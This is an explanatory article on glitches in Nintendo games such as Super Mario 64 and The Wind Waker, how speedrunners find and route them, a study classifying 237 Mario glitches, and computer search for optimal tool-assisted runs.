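Players wanted to get past a basement door that opens only with 30 stars, and they first had to bring MIPS, the rabbit, to it. An ordinary door stood in the way, and Mario can't open a door while carrying something. According to TASVideos, players found that they could push MIPS into the ordinary door so that he was on both sides of it, go through without him, and pick him up from the far side. Using both glitches, they could finish the game with 16 stars.

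In *Super Mario Bros.*, grabbing a vine can put Mario in the wrong place because the game doesn't check that the direction he is facing is valid. The game looks up how far to place him from the vine in a table with entries for facing right and facing left, which it stores as 1 and 2. Pressing left and right together, which a standard controller normally prevents, changes the direction to 3. The direction can also become 0 in another way on a vine. Neither number has an entry, so the game reads whatever lies next to the table in memory and moves Mario by that amount. As -7 describes, this can put him inside the vine, where he normally can't be, or far to the right of it.

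### Errors in the level data

Even correct code can produce errors if the surfaces it works with are faulty. *Super Mario 64* players had long complained that Mario sometimes hit invisible obstacles in mid-air. In April 2024 pannenkoek2012, who had spent 13 years trying to finish the game with as few jump-button presses as possible, released a video of 3 hours and 45 minutes explaining the causes. He had worked on it "day and night" for ten months, according to *This is invisible walls explained, once and for all* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter.

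Some of these invisible walls are deliberate, such as untextured surfaces that keep Mario out of an area. The accidental ones mostly come from the way the game treats ceilings. It sorts every triangle by slope. Triangles within about 0.6 degrees of vertical are walls, and the rest are floors if they face up and ceilings if they face down. A ceiling blocks all the space above it, up to the next floor, which keeps Mario out of the inside of solid objects. In a stone ledge, for example, the underside is a ceiling and the top is a floor, so the game blocks the space between them.

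The rule fails if the floor on top doesn't quite cover the ceiling below. Ukikipedia's *Invisible wall* explains that the blocked region then continues upwards through the gap, without limit if there is no other floor above. One cause of these small gaps is that the game rounds the corners of its surfaces to whole units, which can leave a sliver between two floors that should meet. Another is that the side of a ledge can lean inwards by half a degree. The game still counts it as a wall, but if it is 100 units high, its top edge is nearly one unit further in than its bottom edge, which leaves a strip of ceiling with no floor over it.

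Most of these strips are only one unit thick, so Mario usually passes through them. At 32 units per frame, the four positions tested in each frame are 8 units apart, so one of them lands on the strip in about one crossing out of eight. At 4 units per frame or less, he always hits it. A user called Macil gives the same fraction in a Tildes discussion of the video, *Super Mario 64's invisible walls explained once and for all*. As a child, Macil had suspected that jumping at such places was safer at higher speed, but had dismissed the idea as superstition.

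Other errors in level data let players into areas the designers meant to keep closed. Forward and colleagues cite the castle roof in *Super Mario 64*, which Mario is supposed to reach only after collecting all 120 stars. A precise jump off a wall at the edge of the grounds gets him there at any time. In *Super Mario World* (1990), Mario can throw a turtle's shell through a steep slope instead of along it.

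The explanation of invisible walls also helped a player open a one-way door from the wrong side. Mario can leave through the door at the bottom of a slide in the course Cool, Cool Mountain, but an invisible wall stops him from entering it. Tom's Hardware's *28 years later, unopenable door in Super Mario 64's Cool, Cool Mountain* (2024) reports that Alexpalix got through after studying the video. He lured a large penguin up to the door and wedged Mario between the penguin's surfaces and the door's, where Mario kept falling without landing. From there he could turn Mario toward the door and open it.

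### Two formats for one position

*Super Mario 64* stores Mario's position in floating-point numbers. To find the floor beneath him or the ceiling above him, the game converts each coordinate to a 16-bit integer, which can range from −32,768 to 32,767. A coordinate outside that range wraps around to the other end. For example, 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and the game looks for a floor there.

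As a result, copies of the level's floors recur every 65,536 units in all horizontal directions. Players call them parallel universes. The game tests walls and objects with the original floating-point position, so the copies have no walls, no water and hardly any objects. According to Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, they are hard to reach because each of the four steps in a frame has to end above a floor, or the game cuts the movement short. Players usually travel from one copy to the next in each step, which requires a speed of 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame. Backwards long jumps on a lift would reach that speed on the 25th jump, after about 1.7 seconds.

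No course is large enough for the mismatch to matter at ordinary speeds, so the code, like the 400-unit threshold for walls, works as long as the speed cap keeps speeds in that range.

### Outside the level

Set Side B's *PannenKoek’s Epic 3 3/4-Hour Explanation Of Mysterious Mario 64 Invisible Walls* describes the edges of levels in *Super Mario 64* as mostly places where the floor stops, rather than walls. If a move would leave Mario with no floor beneath him, the game cancels it. This looks like a collision to the player, but Mario can't kick off the edge as he can off a wall. Even the bottomless pits have a floor far below, which kills him when he gets close to it.

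Some glitches still put Mario out of bounds, for example when he loses hold of a ledge or an enemy throws him. He dies at once, and his hat disappears because, according to Ukikipedia's *Out of Bounds*, the game checks for a floor before it decides whether he should be wearing it. Because going out of bounds kills Mario in this game, players mostly use clips to get from one proper area to another. The Nintendo DS remake is less strict. TASVideos describes a run in which the player clips out of bounds on the castle's upper floor, then warps to the top of a staircase that is endless without enough stars.

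A character who leaves the intended path may not trigger the events along it, because games start many events when the player enters a certain place, such as a doorway or a strip of ground. *Super Mario 64* doesn't check for warps during its four movement steps, so a fast enough Mario can pass through an entrance without being moved to the next area. Players have passed through the wall of water in front of the course Dire, Dire Docks this way. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a level normally ends when Mario slides down a flagpole and the flag comes down. If he has clipped into the block at the base and touches the pole from inside, the level ends sooner because the flag doesn't move.

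Players can also arrive somewhere before the game has prepared it. The room behind a locked door in *Super Mario 64* may not load when Mario goes through at high speed. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario 64 glitches* gives an example involving moles that pop out of holes. Each mole starts invisible in a storage position, and the game moves it to a hole only when Mario comes within 1,500 units of one. Mario can reach a mole still in storage by clipping through a mesh wall in Hazy Maze Cave, and the game freezes if he attacks it.

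The most famous place outside a level is the Minus World in *Super Mario Bros.* The game keeps a single variable for where the pipes on the screen lead, and updates it as the screen scrolls. At the end of level 1-2, Mario can clip through a wall and reach a pipe before the correct destination has loaded. On the cartridge version, the pipe takes him to an underwater level that repeats forever. The Japanese disk version has different data there, so the pipe takes him through three strange but passable levels. After the third, the game returns to the title screen and unlocks its hard mode, as if he had beaten the final castle.

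Speedrunners use the same variable, which stores a pipe's destination, to take shortcuts. When a wall pushes Mario to the right, the screen doesn't scroll, so he can reach one pipe while the variable still holds the previous pipe's destination. In level 4-2, this lets him enter an ordinary pipe and come out in a secret room with warps to later worlds.

### The Moat Door Skip

In *Super Mario 64*, a door below the waterline of the castle moat leads to the basement. Players are supposed to use it only after draining the moat. The normal way into the basement requires a key, which Mario gets by beating Bowser, the game's villain, for the first time. If Mario could open the door underwater, a speedrunner could skip that fight and the course before it.

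Fans had shown with modified copies of the game that the door works underwater, but getting to it was difficult. Mario can open doors only on foot, and he has a single frame after entering the water before he starts to swim. Landing from a jump stops him from opening doors for three frames, so he has to run into the door, but the water keeps him from getting low enough. One of the players who had worked on earlier records called the feat "impossible" in a conversation quoted in the submission notes.

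In 2015 Tyler Kehne saw that parallel universes might solve the problem, since their moats are dry. His first version needed 10 stars, but by 2016 he and several other players had a route that needed none:

1. Near the moat, Mario builds up a very large backward speed with repeated long jumps.
2. He jumps. The height of a jump depends partly on horizontal speed, and with a large enough negative speed the jump goes down instead of up. He crosses the whole depth of the water in one frame and enters Vanish Cap Under the Moat, a small course whose entrance is at the bottom.
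3. This course has a lift, on which he builds up enough speed for parallel universes.
4. He falls out of the bottom of the course. The game puts him back outside the castle, in the water below a waterfall, but keeps his speed in memory. The player restores it by pressing a button as he leaves the water.
5. He moves to a copy of the castle grounds and runs down to the level of the door on the dry floor of the moat. The copy has no door, so he crosses back to the real map while still running and hits the real door in the one frame available.

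The route depends on several separate errors. The missing speed cap lets Mario move fast enough, the jump into the moat takes him past the water in one step, and the mismatch of number formats gives him a dry floor. The developers had left the door unlocked, presumably because they relied on the water to keep players away. The water was a barrier only if Mario moved slowly enough to start swimming, so the missing speed cap let players get through the door.

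The finished run took 4 minutes and 21.67 seconds and appeared twenty years to the day after the game's American release. According to the notes, it was the largest single improvement in its category since December 2007.

Entering a parallel universe on a real Nintendo 64 usually crashed the game, although the same inputs worked in emulators. The team found by experiment that the camera had to stay in the real map, which took six frames to set up, and that Mario had to avoid hitting a wall or the edge of a level while moving between copies of the map. To prevent these collisions, they let go of the joystick on the way back to the real map, which added one frame. Visiting only every fourth copy in each direction would also have prevented them, but it would have ruled out fifteen sixteenths of the possible routes.

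Peter Fedak, another player, later recorded crash data on a modified cartridge and found the cause. When the game tries to convert a floating-point number too large for a 32-bit integer, the console's processor raises an error and the game stops. The Intel processors that people used to run the emulators return a wrong number instead, and the game continues.

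## How players hunt for glitches, and what kinds of error they find

Most speedrunners come across a glitch or two while practising, but people who call themselves glitch hunters do much of the deliberate searching. Source Gaming's *Glitch Hunter* (2016), an interview with a hunter who works on the *Paper Mario* games, describes them as relatively few but vital to speedrunners. According to *Glitch hunting*, a guide on Speedrun.com, many people both speedrun and hunt glitches, and hunting methods vary a good deal in the skill they require and the glitches they uncover.

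### From an odd event to a repeatable trick

Glitch hunters often describe their discoveries as starting with an accident. In the TASVideos thread *How exactly are glitches done in a TAS?*, a member called Mitjitsu says that players work out shortcuts through trial and error and discussion, but nearly always find glitches by luck or experiment. Another member says that a player can deduce how a glitch works, but first needs some evidence that it exists, and gets it by knowing the game well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The tool-assisted runs of *Pokémon Yellow*, for example, took a great deal of skilled programming, but they became possible because a player watching the game's memory saw something unexpected after resetting the game during a save.

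The hunter then tries to make the event happen again. In the forum thread *How do you even...?*, a player who found a glitch in the puzzle game *Antichamber* while testing a strategy for someone else advises others to investigate a single odd occurrence in depth. Savestates, stored copies of the game state, let a hunter return to the same moment as often as necessary. The thread *Glitch hunting questions* recommends using them with a memory viewer, a tool that displays the game's variables while the game runs. Speed Demos Archive's manual *Speedrunning* has a chapter on applying the scientific method to games, and appendices on watching memory and logging the instructions the processor executes.

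Years can pass between noticing a glitch and finding a use for it. One contributor to the thread *Your glitch discoveries* had known since about 2008 that pausing *Super Mario Land 2* rapidly could damage the map as it loaded. In 2011 the same player noticed that pausing while the game lagged could also reset the game or make blocks appear above Mario's head. Another player, Spikeman, then explained that the bug sometimes made the processor treat part of the game's working memory as instructions. With help from a third player, the first player arranged that memory so that the game jumped to its own ending.

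Hunters also start from glitches that other people have found. *How to find glitches/bugs ?* describes one in the Japanese version of *Final Fantasy III*, where swapping equipment during a battle could put the old equipment in the wrong part of the inventory. The fault looked very minor until a player called pirohiko used it to change the characters' classes, teleport around the map and summon airships. Tricks also carry over between games. In *I need tips for glitch/bug hunting*, David asked how to build on a glitch that let him fall through floors, and the first suggestion was to look at similar games.

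Players have been unable to reproduce some of the glitches they have seen. In September 2013 a player known as DOTA_TeaBag was playing *Super Mario 64* when Mario teleported to a higher part of the level. In 2015 pannenkoek2012, the player who later explained the invisible walls, offered $1,000 to anyone who could recreate the event without modifying the game, and nobody has claimed the money. Changing a single bit of the game's memory has the same effect. Forward and colleagues report the common belief that a cosmic ray flipped the bit, though a hardware fault or electrical interference could also have done it. If the cause lay outside the program, there may be no sequence of inputs that reproduces the glitch.

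Hunters can also look for errors by reading reconstructed source code, such as that of *Super Mario 64*. One programmer found after a quick look that the game writes to the wrong place in memory if a one-byte sound setting is too large. Hunters rarely use the automatic methods common in computer security, according to Forward and colleagues. These include fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs would lead to each part of the code. Hunters mostly try to explain isolated reports, or repeat the same actions many times in case something goes wrong.

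### Fitting a glitch into a run

Once a trick works, players have to decide whether and where to use it. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) distinguishes operational routing, which is planning the path through a single stretch of the game, from strategic routing, which is planning the order of events from the start to the ending. Speedrunners usually use "routing" to mean the strategic kind. They call it sequence breaking when a glitch changes the order of progress that the designers intended. Each new sequence break can make the best existing route obsolete, and nobody can list the possible routes in advance because nobody knows which glitches will be found.

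A single discovery can matter more than years of refinement. By 2019, speedrunners of *Ocarina of Time* had reduced the record to just under 17 minutes. It then fell to 7 minutes and 48 seconds over a few months because, Kotaku Australia reports, they had learned to manipulate the game's data and warp ahead. TASVideos calls the glitch Stale Reference Manipulation and describes a tool-assisted run that uses it to make the game execute instructions the player chooses and go to the credits.

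### Barrier Skip in *The Wind Waker*

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a 2002 Nintendo GameCube game, the hero Link visits a sunken castle early on to fetch a sword. A bridge nearby leads towards Ganon's Tower, where the game ends, but a magical barrier blocks the way. Players are supposed to return much later, after finishing two more temples and collecting the pieces of a relic.

Speedrunners of *The Wind Waker* saw early on how much they would gain by getting past the barrier, but they didn't know how to do it. On the GameCube, the barrier has no edge for Link to go over or around, and entering it knocks him back, according to Zelda Dungeon's *After Nearly 15 Years, Barrier Skipping is Possible in The Wind Waker*. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that by 2016 players had been trying for about five years and had offered a reward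 of at least $800. Dereck Miller, who makes tool-assisted runs of the game, had seen many fake videos.

On August 16, 2016, a runner called Girtana1 posted a video that showed Link beyond the barrier but not how he had got there. Other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Within days, LinkOscuro passed through the barrier in *The Wind Waker HD*, a 2013 remake for a later console. He used item sliding, a recently discovered glitch in the remake that builds up enormous speed, but he couldn't repeat the skip reliably. The skip also seemed to require a pair of boots that takes some time to get. Runners now expected to save about five minutes instead of the hour they had hoped for.

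In early 2017, Girtana1 got through the barrier again, this time on a console running homemade software that recorded the controller's inputs. According to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*, runners soon used the recording to work out a fairly consistent method, lining Link up with a nearby wall and sliding into the barrier at high speed. One of them used it in a run that same night. The record for the remake had been 3 hours and 45 minutes in August 2016, and a run of just over 3 hours was now awaiting verification, though other improvements may account for part of the difference.

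ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Barrier Skip* divides the method into two parts:

1. The player lets the barrier knock Link down once. He then flashes for a moment and can't be hurt. On the last frame of flashing, the player takes out an item that starts a short scene, usually the baton that gives the game its name. From then on, the barrier no longer harms Link or throws him back.
2. The player performs an item slide at the right speed, which carries Link through to the other side.

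Item sliding doesn't exist in the GameCube version, so runners of the original needed another method. They found one in July 2019, as rawmeatcowboy reported in *Speedrunners replicate 'Barrier Skip' glitch in The Legend of Zelda* (2019). It relies on a new trick that lets Link fire unlimited arrows. According to Kotaku Australia, the player fires so many inside the castle that the game starts removing other objects to free memory. The arrows stay in memory when Link goes outside, so the barrier is missing and he can walk across the bridge. Zelda Dungeon's *Wind Waker Barrier Skip Finally Discovered* credits several runners with the find.

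Forward and colleagues use Barrier Skip as an example of persistence, saying that players took years to perform it by accident and then more years to reproduce it. In the remake, however, players reproduced it only a few months after the accident. The GameCube skip came three years after the first success, but it used a new method.

The players conjectured that Link could get through the barrier, but didn't specify how. In the remake, he could move too fast and cancel the knockback, while in the other version the barrier failed to load. A developer who had fixed the speed glitch in the remake would have learned nothing about the arrow glitch in the other version.

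### The A Button Challenge

In *Super Mario 64*, pressing A makes Mario jump. Players in the A Button Challenge try to finish the game, or collect a particular star, with as few A presses as possible, however long it takes. Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge* traces the idea to websites from 2001. One early list came to about 263 presses, but it omitted several stars and all the presses needed to move around the castle. When pannenkoek2012 released his first video for the challenge in August 2013, the count for all 120 stars was about 212, and it fell to 118 within four months.

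The best-known example is Watch for Rolling Rocks, a star in the course Hazy Maze Cave. On January 12, 2016, pannenkoek2012 published a tool-assisted way to collect it with half an A press. Players count half presses because some tricks need A to be held but not newly pressed. Collecting only this star takes a full press, but someone playing the whole game can press A before entering the course and keep holding it, so the trick adds no press to the total.

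The method took 14.8 hours, and about 12 of those went to building up speed for parallel universes, the copies of the level's floors described in the previous section. Repeated long jumps would produce that speed in under two seconds, but each one requires pressing A. In 2017 a bot performed the trick on a real Nintendo 64 in over thirteen hours, according to Kotaku's *Famous Super Mario 64 Trick Involving Parallel Universes Finally Becomes Real*. Later that year pannenkoek2012 found a version that took 5.4 hours.

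He removed the half-press on October 1, 2023, using a glitch that another player, Thadortin, had documented a week before. According to GamesRadar+'s *After 7 years, the most infamous meme in the history of Mario*, the glitch moves a lift out of bounds, and Mario rides it to gain the height that had previously required parallel universes. Completing the star now took about six minutes. The count for the full game stayed at 13, because the half-press had never added to it.

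### A platform that rises 13 units an hour

One press of the A button in the course Bowser in the Fire Sea blocked any attempt to finish the game without jumping. Mario had to get past a pole, and he can jump off a pole only with A. The solution depends on the emulator used by the Wii Virtual Console, Nintendo's service for selling older games on the Wii. Ukikipedia's *Wii VC Round-to-Zero* records that on May 10, 2018, a player called Andru! left his Wii on overnight in this course and found that some platforms, which normally bob up and down in the lava, had risen above their original positions.

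The cause is a single line of code, which runs in every frame:

y = y − 0.58·sin(t),

where y is the platform's height and t is an angle that goes through a full circle every 256 frames. The game stores y in single precision, a format with about seven significant digits. The programmers wrote the constant 0.58 in a way that C, the language they used, treats as double precision, so the game calculates the result with more digits and then has to round it. A Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number it can store, and the errors cancel over a full cycle. The Wii version drops the extra digits, which always rounds towards zero. These platforms start at a height of −3,065, so towards zero means up.

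At that height, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/4,096 apart. When the platform moves down by some distance and later up by the same distance, dropping the extra digits leaves it 1/4,096 higher. Each cycle contains 127 such pairs of moves and lasts about 8.5 seconds. There are 108,000 frames in an hour, so the drift is

(127/256) × (1/4,096) × 108,000 ≈ 13.08 units per hour.

Above −2,048, the storable numbers are twice as close together, so the platform drifts half as fast. Its drift halves again at −1,024, and so on until it stops around zero. (Ukikipedia's text gives 254 rises per cycle, but its formula correctly uses 127.)

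Players at first expected to wait eight days for the platform to get high enough. SaucedButLeaking wrote at the time, in *Rounding error in Wii VC allows for completion of Super Mario 64*, that nobody had done it yet. Emilia Blue did it on a real console on June 20, 2018, after several failed attempts by others. By then, players had shortened the wait to about three days with a trick that stores the vertical speed Mario gains from touching lava and uses it later to launch him upwards.

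The speedrunner Marbler combined these techniques between May 18 and 21, 2024, finishing the game on the Wii Virtual Console in 86 hours and 48 minutes without pressing A. He told Kotaku that he left the console running for 6 hours, came back to touch the lava and store the speed, punched to move Mario to the edge of the platform, and then waited another 72 hours. By the drift formula, the platform takes just under 78 hours to climb from −3,065 to −2,048, where it slows down, so he left at almost exactly that point.

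The last course was harder to execute. Marbler needed a Chuckya, an enemy that picks Mario up and throws him, to throw him to a higher platform. Chuckyas normally avoid ledges, but this rule doesn't apply in the air. A Chuckya walking down a slope bounces slightly, so the game treats it as airborne. The game also stops moving a Chuckya once Mario is far enough away, which let Marbler freeze it in mid-fall and turn it in the right direction. The throw is partly random, and only 1 direction in 32 would have worked. But the Chuckya also turns for 15 frames if it reaches the edge of the map, so Marbler started the throw there, which raised the odds to 18 in 32.

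He estimated that he had spent 150 to 200 hours practicing and 50 to 100 researching. Tool-assisted runs usually come first, but he had none to follow. The *Super Mario 64* community accepts such runs only if they play back correctly on a console, and problems with the Wii version make that nearly impossible for long recordings.

Finishing the original Nintendo 64 version still requires one press. Collecting all 120 stars took 13 presses at the time of the Rolling Rocks discovery and 11 by November 2026. On the Wii version, players can now collect 100 stars without a press. These counts are for the best known methods, most of which need tools. Ukikipedia lists 216 presses as the record for collecting all 120 stars in real time.

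Kotaku Australia observes that working within constraints reveals new things about a game. The A Button Challenge did this by giving people a reason to examine slow methods that speedrunners ignore, such as waiting three days for a platform to rise. Even so, somebody discovered the platform's movement by accident, and only because they had left the right version of the game running all night in the right course.

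### 237 glitches in four Mario games

Forward and colleagues asked whether the glitches that players find are the same errors that occur in ordinary software. They took lists of glitches for *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Bros. 3*, *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64* from Super Mario Wiki and matched each glitch to a programming weakness. They started with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that security engineers use to describe software faults, then grouped the weaknesses using Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a broader scheme that has eight categories despite its name.

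One author classified the glitches in the three two-dimensional games, and another classified those in *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the results, and all the authors discussed them until they agreed. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the two-dimensional games. For *Super Mario 64* they relied on videos because they lacked the skill to perform the tricks.

The shares for each game were as follows, in per cent:

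| Type of error | *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) | *Super Mario World* (1990) | *Super Mario 64* (1996) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 28 | 41 | 39 | 54 | 45 |
| Error handling | 12 | 20 | 17 | 22 | 19 |
| Input handling | 50 | 28 | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Code quality | 6 | 9 | 25 | 4 | 9 |
| Badly defined boundaries | 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Number of glitches | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

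A single glitch in *Super Mario 64* fell outside these groups. (The paper's prose puts input handling at a third of all glitches, but its own counts give 42 out of 237, which is 18%.)

Errors of time and state arise when a program does things in the wrong order or keeps outdated information. The most common was incomplete cleanup, which accounted for 32 glitches. If Mario dies while climbing a vine in one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, he can start again still climbing, even though there is no vine. *Super Mario 64* had 17 glitches in which the game checks a condition and acts on it too late. In one, a race against a turtle to a flagpole starts when Mario comes near the turtle, but the clock doesn't start until Mario lands. A player who shoots him from cannon to cannon until he lands at the flagpole wins in zero seconds.

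Error handling mostly covers situations the programmers hadn't planned for. In this scheme, input handling includes arithmetic and memory errors as well as trusting bad input. For example, a player with 128 lives in *Super Mario Bros.* who loses one gets a game over, because the number of lives is too large for its format. Two glitches in *Super Mario 64* belong to the existing category "numeric range comparison without minimum check", which fits the game's lack of a limit on backward speed.

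The catalogue had no suitable entry for 58 of the glitches, nearly a quarter, so Forward and colleagues created seven new types:

- Bad boundary definition (20 glitches): the level data let players reach a place that should be closed, such as the castle roof.
- Correct but surprising behaviour (14): the code does what it should, but the result looks wrong. If Mario enters a pipe too early in a scrolling level of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, he loses a life after he is already inside.
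- Entity limit (9): the game has room for only so many objects, and enemies can become invisible when the slots are full.
- State exit too early (5): something leaves one state before the next is ready. Mario can get off a turtle shell so quickly that the level's music restarts although the shell's music never played.
- Incorrectly shared behaviour (5): one object behaves like another. In one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, a flying bullet can act as a lift.
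- Improper correction of illegal state (3): a repair causes a new error, as when the game pushes Mario further into a wall.
- Failure to recheck a condition (2): in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a growing vine stops for good if it scrolls off the screen.

Forward and colleagues think most of these errors could also occur in other software. They consider bad boundaries the most specific to games, because few other programs move a character around a space, but they ask whether virtual reality developers will repeat the mistakes.

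### Why the errors changed

Between 1985 and 1996, the share of input errors fell from 50% to 5%, while errors of time and state rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers became more experienced and that better programming languages caught simple mistakes. The games also grew. *Super Mario Bros.* has just over 8,000 lines of assembly code, which spells out individual processor instructions, while the reconstructed code of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000 lines, mostly in C. A larger program tracks more things at once, so there are more ways for them to get out of sync.

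This explanation is plausible, though four games are a small sample. The person who first classified the glitches in *Super Mario 64* did not classify the others, which could explain why all 17 late-acting checks are in that game. The difference in classifiers can't explain the whole trend, because the share of input errors had already dropped from 50% to 14% across the three games that one author classified. The number of input errors also fell, from 16 in the first game to 6 in *Super Mario 64*, the last, even though its list is more than three times as long.

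The counts cover only glitches that someone found and thought worth recording. If speedrunners look hardest for ways to skip parts of a level, a wiki will contain more faulty boundaries than a random sample of the program's errors would. The study deliberately did not use the reconstructed code of *Super Mario 64*, and it reports that its largest error-handling category may include glitches that belong elsewhere. All four games are famous and come from one series and one company, so the percentages may not hold for a game with few players.

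Two earlier classifications were broader but less detailed. Wilma Alice Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge, in *Creative uses of software errors* (2007), collected 751 glitches from 155 games, about five per game compared with 59 in the Mario study. They assigned causes to 580 of them, using ten codes in three groups, but the codes were broad, and one was just "bad code". Chris Lewis and colleagues (2010) sorted bugs by how they appear to a player and did not try to explain them. They mainly divided bugs into those visible in a single state of the game and those visible only over time.

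Two types of glitch occur in all three classifications: characters or objects in places where they shouldn't be, and strange responses to unusual situations. Bainbridge and Bainbridge attribute the strange responses to bizarre moves by the player, while Lewis and colleagues attribute them to poor decisions by the game. Forward and colleagues connect these responses to the policy of keeping a game running through almost any error, since a crash would destroy the player's progress. They also informally examined *Super Mario Maker 2* (2019), which imitates the older games without sharing their code, and found that players had again reported ways to pass through surfaces and odd behaviour on slopes.

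## Tool-assisted speedruns as a search over inputs

A glitch saves time only if it comes at the right point in a run, after the right preparation. The makers of tool-assisted speedruns plan this frame by frame. Because the games are deterministic, this planning can be stated as an exact mathematical problem. For a few short games and levels, computers have searched enough of the possibilities to establish the fastest possible time.

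### The size of the problem

As before, s(t) is the game state at frame t, i(t) is the input, and the program f computes the next state from the two. The run starts in state s(0), and G is the set of states in which the game counts as finished. The task is to find the smallest n for which some list of inputs i(0), i(1), …, i(n − 1) leads to a state s(n) in G. Computer scientists call this state-space search. *A Survey of Parallel A\** (2017) describes it as a search through a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions leading from one state to another. The best solution is the path with the lowest total cost, and in a speedrun each edge has a cost of one frame.

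The Nintendo Entertainment System controller has eight buttons, each either pressed or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs per frame. One second of play, or 60 frames, therefore has 256⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴, possible input sequences. A standard controller prevents opposite directions from being pressed together, which reduces the choices to 144 per frame but still leaves about 3 × 10¹²⁹ sequences.

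Many of these lists lead to the same state, though. A five-minute run of *Super Mario Bros.* lasts roughly 17,700 frames and allows about 10^42,600 lists of inputs. The console has just over four kilobytes of memory for the game's data and the picture, which can be in at most about 10^10,600 different states. Nearly every list must therefore end in a state that some other list also reaches. From then on, the same inputs have the same effect, so a search can keep the shorter list and drop the other.

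The standard method for such problems, A-star, also saves work by exploring the most promising states first. It ranks each state by the time taken to reach it plus an estimate of the time remaining, and it guarantees the fastest path only if the estimate is never too high. Cook and colleagues describe a well-known A-star program by Robin Baumgarten that played a game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, with last-second escapes that looked much like a tool-assisted run. In a game, a natural estimate of the remaining time is the remaining distance divided by the character's top speed. If a glitch lets the character exceed that speed, the estimate is too high, and the program may miss the faster path that uses the glitch.

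### Working by hand

Many authors search only a tiny part of this space, guided by what they know about the game. They play a short stretch from a savestate, reload it if the result is disappointing, and keep the best attempt. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* reports that a player called Morimoto made an 11-minute run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* this way in 2003, and that many people who saw the video took it for live play. Each return to a savestate followed by new recording counts as a re-record, and authors publish the total with the run.

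Keeping the fastest attempt at each section doesn't always produce the fastest run. In Bowser in the Sky, the last level of *Super Mario 64*, some platforms rotate on a fixed cycle, and a player who arrives sooner may find them in a worse position. According to the notes to a run on TASVideos, a player called Plush found a faster start to this level in March 2018. Plush had trouble keeping the time saved past the first rotating lift, and the final gain was one frame.

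Authors can also replace trial and error with calculation, because they can see the game's variables. While making their 2016 run of *Super Mario 64*, the team that opened the moat door couldn't reproduce the fastest known way past the corner of a clock. Tyler Kehne worked out the reason. When Mario punches, the game tests a point 50 units in front of him, and if that point is within 5 units of a wall, he recoils and loses his speed. From this rule and the position of the two walls, Kehne derived the lowest speed that works when Mario faces the wall at an angle θ from head-on:

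v = 103 × (cos θ − 0.9) / sin θ.

At 1.5 degrees this gives about 392 units per frame, near the lower end of the narrow range described in the section on passing through walls. The team could then rule out every slower approach without trying it.

Another way to save work is splicing, which the same team did for two of the Bowser fights by copying parts of other players' input files into its own. Copied inputs work only if the game's state at the join matches the original in every way that affects the outcome. One extra call to the random number generator beforehand can make an enemy behave differently, and the rest of the copied inputs then no longer work.

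Between April 2017 and November 2019, several players refined the known route of the 2016 run, saving five frames or fewer at a time. The next improvement saved 149 frames, or about five seconds, much more than all of those refinements combined. It used a glitch called a squish cancel, in which the game starts to crush Mario but then pushes him out, leaving him standing with his speed intact. A player called bad_boot had discovered the glitch while trying to save an A press in a different level.

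Which run is shortest also depends on how time is measured. The *Super Mario 64* players decided to minimise time on a real console, where the game lags when there is too much on the screen. In one course, IsaacA changed the camera angle, which added five frames of input but avoided eight frames of lag, making the run faster on a console.

### Programs that do the searching

Several games have tools that automatically search short stretches of input. *Wafel*, a tool for *Super Mario 64*, lets other programs control the game, and its documentation lists scripting and brute force as the intended uses. A script can change an input in any frame and read a variable in any later one. In an example from the documentation page *Struct Timeline*, changing the Start button input in the first 1,000 frames puts Mario in a different level at frame 1,500.

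*CelesteTAS EverestInterop* lists several tools that search for inputs in *Celeste*. Featherline looks for good inputs for flying with a feather. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate solutions and repeatedly alters and combines the better ones. Another tool tries combinations of inputs until the character reaches an exact position. A third changes the inputs of a finished run, usually at random, to see whether the run gets faster. Its documentation, *Radeline*, calls it a "chaos monkey". Random changes can improve a run, but they can't show that it is the best possible.

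These programs sometimes find new glitches. The user slamo reported on TASVideos that a genetic algorithm for the emulator BizHawk had helped find a new clip in *Pac-in-Time*, a Game Boy game.

The most thorough of the documented solvers is Jaffar, written for the DOS version of *Prince of Persia*, a 1990 game in which the player has an hour to escape from a dungeon and rescue a princess. Its author goes by eien86 on TASVideos and publishes the code under another name, SergioMartin86, in *Jaffar*. Unlike the fuzzers and autonomous explorers that look for errors anywhere in a game, Jaffar has a fixed goal, which is to finish a level in as few frames as possible. It uses breadth-first search, which examines everything reachable in one frame, then everything reachable in two, and so on:

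1. The user supplies a savestate from the start of a level and a script of rules that describe how to solve it.
2. From every state in its database, the program tries each possible move for one frame.
3. It computes a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, for each resulting state. If the same hash has occurred recently, it treats the new state as a duplicate. The documentation gives 100 frames as an example of how far back it looks.
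4. It stores the new states, up to a limit on memory that the user sets, and repeats the process for the next frame.

The first state to reach the exit has used the fewest frames, unless the program discarded a state that would have led to a faster route. It could discard one because of a rule in the script, a lack of memory or, very rarely, a hash shared by two different states.

Memory is the main constraint. A savestate takes up 2,714 bytes, so a billion of them would fill 2.7 terabytes. Jaffar therefore stores only the bytes of each state that differ from the starting savestate, using three bytes per difference, plus half a byte for each move that led to that state. The user can also choose not to store the moves.

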